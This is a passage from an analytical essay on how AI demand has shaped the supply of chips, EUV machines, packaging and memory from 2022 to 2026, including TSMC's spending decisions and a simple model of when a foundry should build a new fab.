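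Labour is harder to replace. OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, employed about 5,000 people during construction. At that ratio, 100 gigawatts would need about 417,000 workers. The United States has 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers. Higher wages can draw people from other building work, and builders can order whole sections of a data centre from factories in Asia with the cabling and cooling already installed. Patel calls labour a "humongous constraint" but expects these measures to be enough.

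Shortages like these can hold up AI for a year, but they give early buyers little lasting advantage. Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months, so a company that starts late can soon catch up.

### Fabs, packaging and memory

According to SemiWiki, TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei told investors in 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, with "no shortcuts". The total of three to five years is close to Epoch AI's estimate.

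Urgent demand can save some of this time. TSMC said in its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the building for its second Arizona fab was complete, and that strong customer demand had led it to move up the start of production to the second half of 2027. By October it was aiming for the third quarter, according to 张 (2026) in *台积电法说会*. Even on the faster schedule, volume production starts about a year and a half after the building is finished, because TSMC has to install and adjust the machines.

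At the same October meeting, TSMC announced another N3 fab in Tainan, Taiwan, with production due in the first half of 2028. That is at most 20 months later, less than Wei's minimum for construction alone. TSMC had probably begun preparing the site before the announcement, so part of the lead time had already passed.

TSMC can avoid some construction by reusing older buildings. An analyst quoted in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (Lapedus, 2026) reported that TSMC was converting some of its 28-nanometre space to 3-nanometre production. The older process doesn't use EUV, so the converted space still needs new EUV machines.

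Packaging lines are much simpler than fabs, and the packaging shortage of around 2024 eased enough within a year or two that another step became scarcer than packaging.

Part of the delay in relieving the memory shortage came before construction started. Patel's firm had argued since 2024 that reasoning models would need far more memory, because they keep long stretches of text in memory while they work. By Patel's account, memory prices took about a year to reflect this, and manufacturers took another three to six months to start building. The fabs take two years to build, so Patel expects no significant new ones until late 2027 or 2028. Higher prices in 2024 might have saved most of the first 15 to 18 months, but not the two years of construction.

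In the meantime, manufacturers look for space they already have or can buy. Micron, for example, bought a fab in Taiwan from a company that makes older kinds of chips. Companies can't quickly switch a processor fab to memory, because making memory requires a different mix of machines.

AI companies could also use ordinary memory instead of HBM, which would give them about four times as many bits from each wafer. But an HBM stack delivers about 2.5 terabytes of data a second, while ordinary memory along the same edge of a processor delivers 64 to 128 gigabytes, so the processor would be idle most of the time. Ordinary memory might suit some slow background tasks, but Patel thinks that customers with the most valuable work will keep paying for speed.

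### Why EUV machines depend on early orders

An EUV machine takes more than a year to arrive after a chipmaker orders it, and by July 2026 ASML had sold nearly all its planned output through 2027, according to Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*. The analyst quoted by Lapedus estimated that TSMC needed about 45 machines in 2027 but could get only 38 of the 88 that ASML might make. TSMC could offer more money for the other seven, but then a rival such as Samsung or Intel would go without. Higher bids increase the total number of machines only if ASML and its suppliers expand.

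The same thing happened with TSMC's wafers. Nvidia committed early to orders it could not cancel. Google had plenty of money but didn't realize until late in 2025 that it needed more chips for 2026. By then, Patel reports, TSMC could offer perhaps 5–10% more for that year.

ASML is cutting the time it takes to build and test an EUV machine from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. The same clean room, the dust-free space where ASML assembles machines, can then produce about 40% more machines a year. Some of the savings come from shorter tests. ASML is also converting clean-room space from research to production, which helps chipmakers now but could slow work on later machines. If it does, heavy AI demand would bring some capacity sooner but delay future improvements.

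Making the parts may be harder to speed up than assembling the machines. Each machine needs about 18 curved mirrors, which the German company Zeiss makes by depositing many extremely thin layers of metal, and a small defect can ruin a mirror. Patel guesses that fewer than 1,000 people at Zeiss work on the mirrors, and nobody can train replacements quickly. ASML has more than 10,000 suppliers. Once a machine works, ASML takes it apart, flies it to the customer and spends months putting it back together.

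Still, technical limits only partly explain the shortage of 2026. ASML once planned capacity for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, according to Evertiq, but it expects to ship only about 65 in 2026. The plan suggests that ASML thought 90 was achievable and that earlier orders from chipmakers could have produced more machines by now, though it doesn't prove that Zeiss and the other suppliers could have delivered enough parts.

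Patel suggested that an investor could create such orders by paying ASML $1 billion for the right to buy ten machines in two years, then selling that right to a chipmaker once the shortage became obvious. He doubted that ASML would agree. By October, though, chipmakers were already asking to order several years ahead.

### How much AI compute EUV machines allow

Patel calculates that adding one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips a year takes about three and a half EUV machines. A gigawatt requires about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 wafers from a 5-nanometre process and 170,000 memory wafers. Each N3 wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes, and the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time completes about 590,000 passes a year.

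Chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines in early 2026. By this calculation, those machines could have made enough chips for 70 to 85 gigawatts a year if they had been used only for AI, but the industry was adding only 20 to 30 gigawatts a year. EUV was therefore not yet the main limit. Patel thought a shortage of finished clean rooms would hold production back more in 2026 and 2027, and expected EUV to become the main limit in 2028 or 2029. That may happen sooner, since TSMC's need for 45 machines in 2027 implies that it will have clean-room space for them.

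Patel assumed that ASML would make about 70 machines in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly over 100 by 2030. ASML's forecasts have risen since. In April it expected to ship 60 in 2026 and to have capacity for 80 in 2027, according to a news report reposted on SemiWiki. In July it raised these figures to about 65 in 2026 and 30% more in 2027, and was considering another 30% for 2028 (ASML, 2026). This further increase would bring output to about 110 machines in 2028, two years before Patel expected it to pass 100. ASML could do all this in its existing clean rooms, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). In October ASML said that even these plans would not fully meet demand, and it had already started building a second large campus in Eindhoven.

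But even a large increase in annual output raises the total number of machines slowly. The table starts from 275 machines and uses Patel's estimate of 3.5 machines per gigawatt.

| ASML's output | Machines by end of 2030 | AI chips per year if all work for AI | Growth in machines per year, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's forecast | 700 | 200 GW | 21% |
| ASML's plan to 2028, then no further growth | 755 | 216 GW | 22% |
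| 30% growth every year to 2030 | 864 | 247 GW | 26% |

In the last row, ASML makes 186 machines in 2030, nearly twice as many as Patel expected. Yet the total is only 23% higher. To make a large difference by 2030, ASML would have needed to start expanding several years ago.

Better machines could change these figures more than extra ones. ASML told investors that it will ship 30% more machines in 2027 than in 2026, and that they will provide about 45% more wafer capacity because the newer models are more productive. It also sells upgrades for machines that chipmakers already own. An ASML manager quoted in Finviz's *ASML's Latest EUV Breakthrough Puts Would-Be Rivals Further Behind* expects speeds to rise from about 220 wafers an hour to about 330 by the end of the decade. If every machine became 50% faster, Patel's 700 machines could support 300 gigawatts a year instead of 200.

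The manager's figure of 220 wafers an hour is also almost three times the 75 that Patel assumes. Part of the difference may be because difficult layers need more light, and so more time, than a machine's official speed allows for. At 220 wafers an hour, a gigawatt would need only 1.2 machines, and 700 machines could support about 600 gigawatts. So Patel identifies a real bottleneck, but the limit of 200 gigawatts is very uncertain.

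These growth rates help estimate how much of an early gain lasts. TSMC says its capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). If the number of EUV machines grows by 22% a year and each machine also becomes about 10% faster each year, EUV capacity could grow by about 35% a year. Suppose AI demand raises chip capacity growth from 7% a year to between 22% and 35%, while chips improve by 40% a year as in the worked model. The formula for the lasting lead then implies that 25–37% of T would last, where T is how much earlier suppliers speed up. The true share could be lower, because TSMC's historical figure includes older processes and advanced capacity has probably grown faster.

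Spending more at TSMC cannot by itself raise these rates. 黃 (2026) reports in *年年砸千億美元仍不夠？* that a veteran Taiwanese analyst doubted the company could keep up with demand even if it spent nearly $100 billion a year. TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, partly because chipmaking equipment remains scarce.

Money could bring older fabs into use, since 7-nanometre chips don't need EUV. Patel thinks this could happen if compute becomes valuable enough, but expects the chips to be much worse than the gap in raw calculating speed suggests. This is because a large model runs on many processors at once, and smaller or older chips lose more time passing data to each other.

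### How soon better chips arrive

AI demand has not visibly shortened the interval between process nodes. TSMC launched N5 in 2020 and N3 in 2022, began volume production of N2 at the end of 2025, and plans to follow with A14, the next full generation, in 2028. The interval might have grown even longer without money from AI, because each improvement takes more research than the last.

Money for research is also plentiful. TSMC spent $30 billion on research over five years, compared with $167 billion on capital projects, and Nvidia's earnings in 2025 alone were about three times that research spending. More money can pay for more experiments at once, but engineers still have to learn from one set of wafers before they design the next, and each wafer goes through thousands of steps in the fab. TSMC's customers also have to start working with the company at least two to three years in advance.

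Newer equipment has to mature as well. ASML already sells a more precise EUV machine, called High-NA, and Intel uses it to make some of its processors. 张 reports that TSMC will wait until 2030, when it expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for volume production. Newer nodes also make expansion more expensive. TSMC says that N2 capacity costs substantially more per wafer than N3 capacity, and that A14 capacity will cost even more. A fixed budget therefore buys fewer wafers (K) when it is spent on better chips (a higher e).

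Better chip designs can greatly speed up some AI work without a new manufacturing node, using the same wafers and EUV machines. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors use the same generation of manufacturing technology, and Blackwell does two or three times as many calculations. Patel says Blackwell can be about 20 times faster than Hopper at running large models such as DeepSeek's when each user needs 100 tokens (roughly, words) a second. That figure applies only to this kind of work. Much of the gain comes from faster connections between chips.

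Faster chip design would therefore help AI even if fabs could not expand. If AI tools do more of the design and checking, earlier progress in AI could also lead directly to earlier chips, without chipmakers having to predict demand.

There is little evidence yet that this is happening. In *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected* (2026), Shibo Chen, an architect at the chip company Tenstorrent, predicts that development times could fall to a third of their current length even if research spending stays flat. Chen says that engineers can often fix in days design problems that used to take weeks or months, and that many advanced chips will eventually take only six to nine months to develop. But Chen gives no data, and credits faster testing on real hardware and less time waiting for other people, without saying that AI is the cause.

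As a rough example, suppose a new AI chip takes 24 months to reach volume production, with 15 months spent on design and checking and nine on prototypes and manufacturing. Cutting design and checking to five months reduces the total to 14. If the company still releases a new chip every two years, customers get each one ten months earlier, but chips don't improve any faster after that.

If the company releases a new chip every 14 months instead, progress speeds up permanently. Suppose chips improve by 40% a year, with half of that (in logarithmic terms) from design and half from new nodes and memory. Faster releases speed up only the design half, so the overall rate rises to about 58%. With chip capacity growing by 10% a year, the formula for the lasting lead gives about two and a half months for every year that early AI use brings these tools forward. The lead would be longer if AI also helped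 develop new process nodes, and shorter if each new design offered a smaller improvement than before. Chen also expects production limits to become visible sooner as design speeds up, since a company that finishes a chip early still needs TSMC to make it.

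## How chip supply responded to AI demand, 2022 to 2026

TSMC was unprepared for the boom that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the years since then are the closest thing to a direct test of how chip supply responds to demand.

### More silicon or better silicon

Epoch AI records how many AI chips Nvidia sold each quarter and how much computing power they added, measured against the H100, which Nvidia began selling in 2022. Nvidia's sales are the best guide to the whole period because its chips provide over 60% of all AI compute and records for most other companies begin only in 2024.

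The table counts dies, the pieces of silicon that a factory cuts from a wafer, because counting processors would be misleading. Each H100 contains one large die, while each processor in the next generation, Blackwell, contains two. A Blackwell processor does about 2.5 times as many calculations as an H100, but only about 1.26 times as many per die.

| Year to the third quarter of | Computing power sold | Dies sold | Computing power per die |
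|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4.6× | 1.8× | 2.6× |
| 2024 | 2.4× | 2.7× | 0.9× |
| 2025 | 2.9× | 1.8× | 1.6× |
| All three years | 32× | 8.7× | 3.7× |

In logarithmic terms, more silicon accounts for 62% of the growth over the three years and better silicon for 38%. The split changed a lot from year to year. In 2023 Nvidia's customers moved from the older A100 to the H100, which does about three times as many calculations per die. In 2024 they mostly bought more H100s.

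Export controls distort the figures for the last two years. Nvidia sold Chinese customers the H20, a processor it had slowed down to comply with American rules. An H20 uses as much silicon as an H100, but Epoch AI counts it as 15% of one. Sales of the H20 grew in 2024 and nearly stopped in 2025, which lowers the growth in computing power per die in the second row and raises it in the third. Without the H20, computing power per die rises about 1.2-fold in each of those two years.

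The table counts only raw calculations, so it understates how much the chips improved for some work. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a finding from November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that growth in the largest AI systems was split more evenly between the number of chips and the performance of each chip. Between 2019 and 2025, both grew 1.6-fold a year, and the systems' computing power grew 2.5-fold a year. But a company can build a larger system by putting more of the world's chips in one place, without any extra chip production, so Nvidia's total sales are better evidence of how production grew.

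The extra silicon could have come from diverting existing capacity or from expanding it. At TSMC's historical rate of about 7% a year, capacity would have grown 1.23-fold over the three years, while Nvidia's die sales grew 8.7-fold. On that assumption, expansion accounts for about 6% of the growth in computing power, diversion for 56% and better chips for 38%. If capacity for advanced chips grew by 20% a year instead, the share from expansion rises to about a sixth and the share from diversion falls to just under half. In both cases, most of the extra silicon came from diversion.

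### AI's share of packaging, memory and wafers

This split is for wafers, which were not the scarcest input in those years. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of the 3- to 5-nanometre logic wafers used to make the most advanced processors.

TSMC expanded its packaging capacity nearly fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Nvidia's die sales also grew 4.8-fold between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025. The close match is partly coincidence, since other companies use the same packaging lines, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), which describes packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025.

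AI companies could get more logic wafers in those years by outbidding other customers, but they couldn't use those wafers until TSMC had built more packaging lines. Much of the growth that looks like diversion of wafers from other customers therefore also depended on new packaging capacity, which TSMC added quickly because AI companies wanted it. Chip designers have since gained other packaging options. Chiam and colleagues report that the packaging firms ASE and Amkor can take over some of the work, and that some Google and Amazon chips will use Intel's packaging technology.

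Micron estimates that the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grew from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Memory makers' total wafer capacity is growing, but most of the increase goes to HBM, leaving little for ordinary memory. Some HBM also shifted from Chinese AI companies to American ones. The four American designers' spending on HBM rose by about $20 billion in 2025, more than the growth of the whole market. Chinese companies had been large buyers until new American export controls took effect, and Samsung shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks in December 2024 alone.

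Getting memory makers to shift more production to HBM has become more expensive. They used to earn much more from HBM than from ordinary memory, which gave them a reason to switch. But the shortage has since raised the price of ordinary memory so much that its profit margins now approach or exceed those on HBM. Chiam and colleagues expect that AI companies will have to pay more for HBM in 2027 to keep memory makers switching.

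For logic chips, the large shift to AI came in 2026, when AI accounted for just under 60% of N3 wafers. That share is forecast to reach 86% in 2027. Neither figure is directly comparable with the earlier 12%, which is the share of all 3- to 5-nanometre wafers used for processors from four designers. The N3 figures cover a single process and also include the networking chips and general-purpose processors (CPUs) in AI servers.

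At its second-quarter rate, TSMC would make about 2 million N3 wafers in 2026, and about 1.2 million of them would go to AI. Epoch AI estimates that the world made 3.2–3.5 million 3- to 5-nanometre wafers in 2025. If that total grew by a quarter in 2026, N3 wafers for AI would be nearly 30% of it. AI's full share of advanced wafers is higher, since Nvidia still makes Blackwell on an older process. By this rough calculation, AI companies could at most about triple their share. That is much more room for growth than N3 alone offers, but they would have to move some of their chips to other processes.

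Some of the factory capacity that looks available for AI processors also couldn't be switched to them, because it already makes CPUs that AI data centres need. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that AI agents need one CPU for every GPU, while chatbots need one for every 12 GPUs.

One forecaster had pointed out in an online discussion that AI's share of chip production, then roughly 20% of TSMC's volume by the forecaster's estimate, could not keep multiplying. Individual AI companies were tripling or quadrupling their hardware spending each year, while total chip production grew far more slowly. If AI spending tripled every year and TSMC's output grew by 20%, AI's share would rise from 20% to 50% after one year and to an impossible 125% after two. The forecaster concluded that by about 2030 either spending growth would have to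 slow or TSMC would have to expand well beyond its usual rate.

The leading AI companies have not slowed down yet. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. TSMC has started to expand faster, but most of the extra capacity won't arrive until 2028 or later.

### When suppliers raised their spending

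TSMC cut its capital expenditure in both of the years after ChatGPT's release and then raised it sharply.

| Year | TSMC's capital expenditure |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Lower than in 2022 |
| 2024 | About $30 billion, lower again |
| 2025 | $41 billion |
| 2026, as planned in January | $52–56 billion |
| 2026, as planned in July and October | $60–64 billion |
| 2027, analysts' forecasts in October | $75–90 billion |

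TSMC's July increase in planned spending was a surprise. Analysts had expected $53.6 billion for the year, and TSMC was putting the extra money into its 2-nanometre process and advanced packaging, according to S&P Global (2026). In October, TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its spending plan unchanged (Focus Taiwan, 2026). It also had nearly 25 construction projects under way, according to 张.

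TSMC's customers have raised their spending much more than their suppliers have. According to The Economist, the five largest cloud companies raised their capital spending from $234 billion in 2024 to a planned $677 billion in 2026, while about 50 of the largest makers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers, networking gear and cooling equipment raised theirs from $153 billion to a planned $223 billion. For every extra dollar the cloud companies planned to spend, these suppliers planned about 16 extra cents. The ratio will be slightly higher now, because TSMC raised its planned spending in July, after The Economist made the comparison.

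The ratio can be low even when suppliers are responding strongly, because a fab costs little compared with the chips it makes over its lifetime. TSMC's accounts are a better guide to its response. It spent $13.8 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *台积电第三季度净利润创新高，2026年全年美元营收同比增速预期上调至约44%* (2026). Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) records $9.7 billion a year earlier. Spending therefore rose 42%, almost the same as the 41% growth in sales. TSMC invested about 30% of its revenue in both quarters, compared with around half in 2022, so it is now expanding in line with its sales and no longer far ahead of them.

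Almost all of that sales growth came from high-performance computing, a category that includes AI processors but also chips for PCs and ordinary servers. Its share of TSMC's revenue rose from 57% to 68% in a year, and its sales grew from about $19 billion a quarter to $32 billion. Sales of everything else grew by only about 5%, so without AI, TSMC would have had little reason to invest so much more.

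Some of the expansion is already producing wafers. TSMC's revenue from 3-nanometre (N3) chips roughly doubled over the same year. Even if prices rose by the 15% that TechNode expected, output must have grown by about three-quarters. AI companies have therefore gained N3 wafers from expansion as well as from phone makers. Some of the new N3 capacity came from converting older lines, though. TSMC has also added a little capacity without building anything. Chiam and colleagues report that it was moving some manufacturing steps to other fabs and expected to run N3 at more than 100% of its rated capacity in late 2026.

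TSMC's C.C. Wei told investors that the spending planned for 2026 would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027, according to Stratechery. The company expects to increase capacity significantly in 2028 and 2029. In the worked model, chipmakers expand faster two years after AI's share of capacity passes one half. AI's share of N3 capacity passed one half in 2026, so the timing is similar, although TSMC began raising its spending a year earlier.

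Packaging capacity more than doubled in 2024, spending on HBM rose sharply in 2025, TSMC's total capital expenditure reached a new high the same year, and ASML raised its production plans for EUV machines in 2026. Suppliers further from AI users generally responded later, perhaps because each one waits for orders from its own customers before it expands. If so, the delays add up, and orders that reach ASML directly could save years. Something similar may be starting in memory, where Epoch AI reports that large customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines.

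### Whether better chips came sooner

There is less evidence that AI demand has made better chips arrive sooner. TSMC's A14 process is still due in 2028. TSMC says more customers are involved in developing A14 than were involved in developing N2 at the same stage. That suggests higher demand for A14, but not an earlier date.

Nvidia may have started releasing new chip generations slightly faster. Epoch AI records the first H100 sales in the third quarter of 2022 and the first Blackwell sales nine quarters later, in the fourth quarter of 2024. The next generation, Rubin, had begun shipping by October 2026, but Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not yet recorded any revenue from it in the quarter that ended in July. Rubin's first sales will therefore come at least seven quarters after Blackwell's, which shortens the interval by six months at most. Two intervals are too few to establish a trend.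 Nvidia probably started work on Blackwell before ChatGPT came out, so Rubin is the first generation whose schedule the AI boom could have influenced from the beginning.

The wait before AI processors use a new process has changed more clearly. Phone makers used to buy most of the early output of each process. TSMC began selling N3 chips in 2023, but the first N3 processors for AI went on sale only in 2025. AMD plans to use N2, which entered volume production at the end of 2025, for the main computing dies of its next processor, the MI400. If the MI400 arrives on time, the wait will have fallen from about two years to about one.

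This earlier access gives AI a one-time gain. Once AI companies buy the first wafers from every new process, they can't get access any sooner, so their chips can improve only as fast as TSMC develops new processes and designers improve the chips. Earlier access is limited in the same way as diversion, but it raises performance per wafer (e) rather than AI's share of wafers (s).

Chip prices show no sign that the AI boom raised the average growth rate of computing power per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. It grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as customers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Blackwell-generation GB300, which Nvidia began selling in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was at launch in 2016, which also works out at 49% a year over nine years.

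AI money may have had an effect even though the rate stayed steady, since chip research gets harder over time. Nvidia's prices also include its profit, which grew during the boom. Epoch AI estimates that the price of an H100 fell 13%, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. The total number sold grew more than fourfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. With a 20% learning rate, that growth should have cut the cost of making an H100 by nearly 40%. Nvidia and its suppliers may have learned that much and kept most of the savings.

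### From overhang to shortage

Second Thoughts describes how this overhang became a shortage by the spring of 2026, as demand grew faster than anyone could add capacity. According to the essay, the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022. That is too high if capacity doubled every seven months, as the essay also states, because at that rate it would be only about 170 times larger by May 2026. The larger figure probably comes from counting only chips sold since the beginning of 2022, as if none had existed before then.

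The seven-month doubling time is also out of date. It comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate that sales had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated growth in 2023 separately from growth in later years. It found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Growth may have slowed further since then, but this could be a lull while customers wait for Rubin.

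AI chip sales and the world's total stock of AI chips can grow at very different rates. By the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia had sold the equivalent of about 10.7 million H100s since the start of 2022. If it had kept selling at that quarter's rate, the total would still have risen by 89% in the next year and 47% in the year after. AI companies could therefore have much more compute for a year or two after chip production stopped growing, so the effects of a fully used overhang should appear first in sales.

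The slowdown after 2023 came too early to be the one the overhang argument predicts, because AI companies still had factory capacity to take over. In 2024 and 2025, AI used only about an eighth of advanced logic wafers. Sales had grown sixfold in 2023 because Nvidia sold far more processors and also switched to a much better one. After that, packaging and then memory limited AI chip production.

Growth also hasn't fallen to the rate that AI could sustain without diverting capacity from other products. That rate is 54% a year in the worked model, while sales are still growing by about 150%. If AI takes 86% of N3 wafers in 2027, little N3 capacity will be left to divert, and growth could start to slow soon afterwards unless AI companies also take over much of N2. TSMC's new fabs should start high-volume production in 2028 and 2029, so sales in those years will show whether new fabs can sustain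 the growth that diversion has supported so far.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported in June 2026 that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. OpenAI had shut down its video generator, Sora, in March to free computing power for more profitable products. In the third quarter, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI processors it makes with Google. These had the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. In the same quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's earlier records, it shipped about 780,000 with the power of 0.8 million H100s, so total computing power grew 2.5-fold while the number of processors barely changed.

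Rental prices show how little spare hardware remains. People in the industry had expected an AI processor to stay useful for three to five years, and the rent for an H100 had been falling as newer models appeared. But between November 2025 and April 2026, when the H100 was more than three years old, its rent rose by about 30%. Companies that can't get new chips are using old ones for longer. This adds to the stock of working AI chips without new production, but like diversion, it has a limit.

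### Other reasons for the spending

AI demand was not the only influence on chip investment in these years, and we can't observe what would have happened without ChatGPT. TSMC's spending jumped in 2021 because of pandemic shortages and expectations of strong demand for 5G phones. When demand for phones and PCs weakened, the company had reason to cut back, so its lower spending in 2023 and 2024 doesn't show that it ignored AI. The pandemic expansion may have helped AI companies by leaving TSMC with more advanced wafers to sell them.

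Governments affected investment too. The United States has subsidised chip factories on its own soil and pressed foreign chipmakers to build there. In July 2026 TSMC promised another $100 billion for Arizona, which brought its planned total there to $265 billion, according to Morningstar. Some of that money pays for capacity that TSMC might otherwise have built in Taiwan. If so, that part of the spending is a response to politics and adds little to the world's supply of chips.

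A simple way to estimate AI's effect on TSMC's capital expenditure is to compare it with what the company might have spent without the AI boom. TSMC's actual and planned spending for 2025 and 2026 totals about $103 billion. If spending had stayed at the 2024 level of $30 billion a year, the total would have been $60 billion, a difference of $43 billion. If spending would have grown by 10% a year anyway, because each new process costs more than the last, the difference is about $34 billion. These estimates don't measure how much of the extra spending TSMC would have done later without the boom.

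The July increase is better evidence on timing, because TSMC changed its plan for a single year within six months. Morningstar attributes the change to cloud companies raising their budgets for 2027. Those budgets are forecasts of demand, but the companies drew them up after the spring shortages, when use had exceeded their plans. In January, TSMC planned to raise its spending by about 32%, to a midpoint of $54 billion. At that growth rate, its spending would have reached the new midpoint of $62 billion about half a year later. Unexpectedly high demand in one spring may therefore have brought TSMC's spending forward by about six months. The effect on chip output will be smaller if some of the extra money went on higher prices for equipment and construction.

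## Why chipmakers build cautiously

When C.C. Wei presented TSMC's 2026 spending plan in January, it was already a record, and he told investors he was "very nervous" about it. Cloud companies had told him that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. But the new fabs would add supply mainly in 2028 and 2029, and he said spending so much without care would be "a big disaster".

Wei had therefore spent three or four months questioning TSMC's customers and the cloud companies that buy their chips. The cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses. According to TSMC's transcript, he also checked their finances and found the companies "very rich". He looked into the supply of electricity, turbines, server racks and cooling as well, since a shortage of any of these could leave chips unused.

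Even after all this, TSMC underestimated demand. In January it expected its 2026 sales to grow by close to 30%. It raised the forecast to slightly above 40% in July (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026) and to 44% in October. TSMC's 2025 sales were $122 billion, so its forecast for 2026 rose by about $17 billion between January and October.

### Who pays for a wrong guess

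Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, thinks TSMC's caution is rational for TSMC but expensive for its customers. A foundry spends nearly all its money on building and equipping fabs, so its costs barely fall if customers stop ordering. Spare capacity would also lower TSMC's prices for years. If TSMC builds too little, much of the loss falls on cloud companies, which miss sales for lack of chips. Thompson thinks those missed sales could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

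Thompson argues that begging TSMC to build more won't help, because TSMC has already declined the risk of doing so. It will take on more risk only if it fears losing business to a rival such as Samsung or Intel, whose own fabs would add still more capacity. But these rivals struggle to win enough customers to threaten TSMC, because getting a chip to work on a new process takes years, and few designers want to risk a worse product to save money on a small part of a system's cost.

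This explains why TSMC might build less than its customers want. Customers can change that by taking over part of the risk, so Thompson goes too far in saying that only competition can.

### When a new fab pays

Suppose a fab costs $30 billion. If AI demand lasts, the fab earns $45 billion over its life after running costs, a profit of $15 billion. If demand fails, it earns only $10 billion, a loss of $20 billion. These are round numbers for illustration. If p is the probability that demand lasts, building pays when

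15p > 20(1 − p),

so p has to be above 20/35, or 57%. A foundry that thinks demand is equally likely to last or fail will not build.

The table shows how the required probability changes. Each gain or loss compares building the fab with not building it.

| Situation | Gain if demand lasts | Loss if demand fails | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | $15 billion | $20 billion | 57% |
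| A customer pays $10 billion in advance | $15 billion | $10 billion | 40% |
| A customer guarantees to buy half the output | $15 billion | $2.5 billion | 14% |
| A rival would otherwise take $10 billion of existing profit | $25 billion | $20 billion | 44% |
| The new fab lowers profits at existing fabs by $5 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion | 67% |

In the second row, the customer gets its $10 billion back as a discount on later chips but loses the money if it doesn't buy them. In the third, it pays full price for half the output whether it needs the chips or not.

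A guarantee protects the foundry only if the customer can pay. If a collapse in AI demand has an even chance of bankrupting the customer, the foundry's average loss rises from $2.5 billion to $11.25 billion, and the required probability rises from 14% to 43%. The effect of a rival is also less certain than the table suggests. If the rival builds too and pushes prices down, the new fab might earn $5 billion less, which raises the required probability from 44% to 50%.

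Heavy use of AI today raises the foundry's estimate of p, the probability that demand will last. Suppose the foundry starts at 50% and then sees AI companies using every chip they can get. It would expect to see this in 80% of cases where demand will last, but also in 50% of cases where demand will fail, since bubbles can begin with heavy use. Its estimate rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%, which is high enough for it to build.

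Using more chips today speeds up chipmaking only if the foundry had not already anticipated the demand. A new fab also can't profit directly from today's shortage, because it won't open for several years and will need customers then.

### Investing in steps

The foundry can also wait for more evidence. Suppose everyone will know in two years whether demand will last. Waiting until then avoids the risk of a loss but gives up two years of profits, say $8 billion, so waiting is worth 7p on average. Building now is worth 35p − 20, which is higher only if p is above 71%. At 62%, building now would make money on average, but less than waiting would.

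The foundry could instead construct the building now for $6 billion and decide in two years whether to spend the other $24 billion on machines. If demand fails, it loses only the $6 billion. This is better than waiting whenever p is above 43%, as long as the machines arrive on time. But a real foundry has to order some of its EUV machines before it knows whether the demand will be there.

TSMC does something similar. It bought a second large piece of land in Arizona partly for more flexibility. In January the schedule for its second Japanese fab still depended on customers and market conditions, but by October TSMC had settled on production in 2028, according to 张. When TSMC promised another $100 billion for Arizona in July, Wei said he had a plan but no firm schedule, and that the timing would depend on the market. TSMC's announced totals therefore include fabs it can still postpone.

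Investors in AI companies face the same choice, which is why Epoch AI expects them to invest in stages rather than pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once. The second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre alone needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. Epoch AI's own GATE model instead implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, a result Epoch AI calls dubious. Investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief to Altman's $7 trillion chip plan.

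If a foundry is waiting for proof that customers will pay for AI, and early use provides that proof two years sooner, T in the worked model is two years. Better forecasting would make early use less important. Epoch AI suggests that future benchmarks might reflect economic value more closely, or researchers might find reliable ways to predict how much more productive each larger model will be. Investors could then pay for the next step without waiting for sales.

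Current hardware use also helps a foundry less with distant decisions than with near ones. Wei says that developing a process such as A14, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years. A14 is due in 2028, so TSMC must have started work on it between about 2021 and 2023. Demand in 2026 came too late to influence the decision to develop A14, but it can still affect how many A14 fabs TSMC builds.

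### Forecasts and shortages

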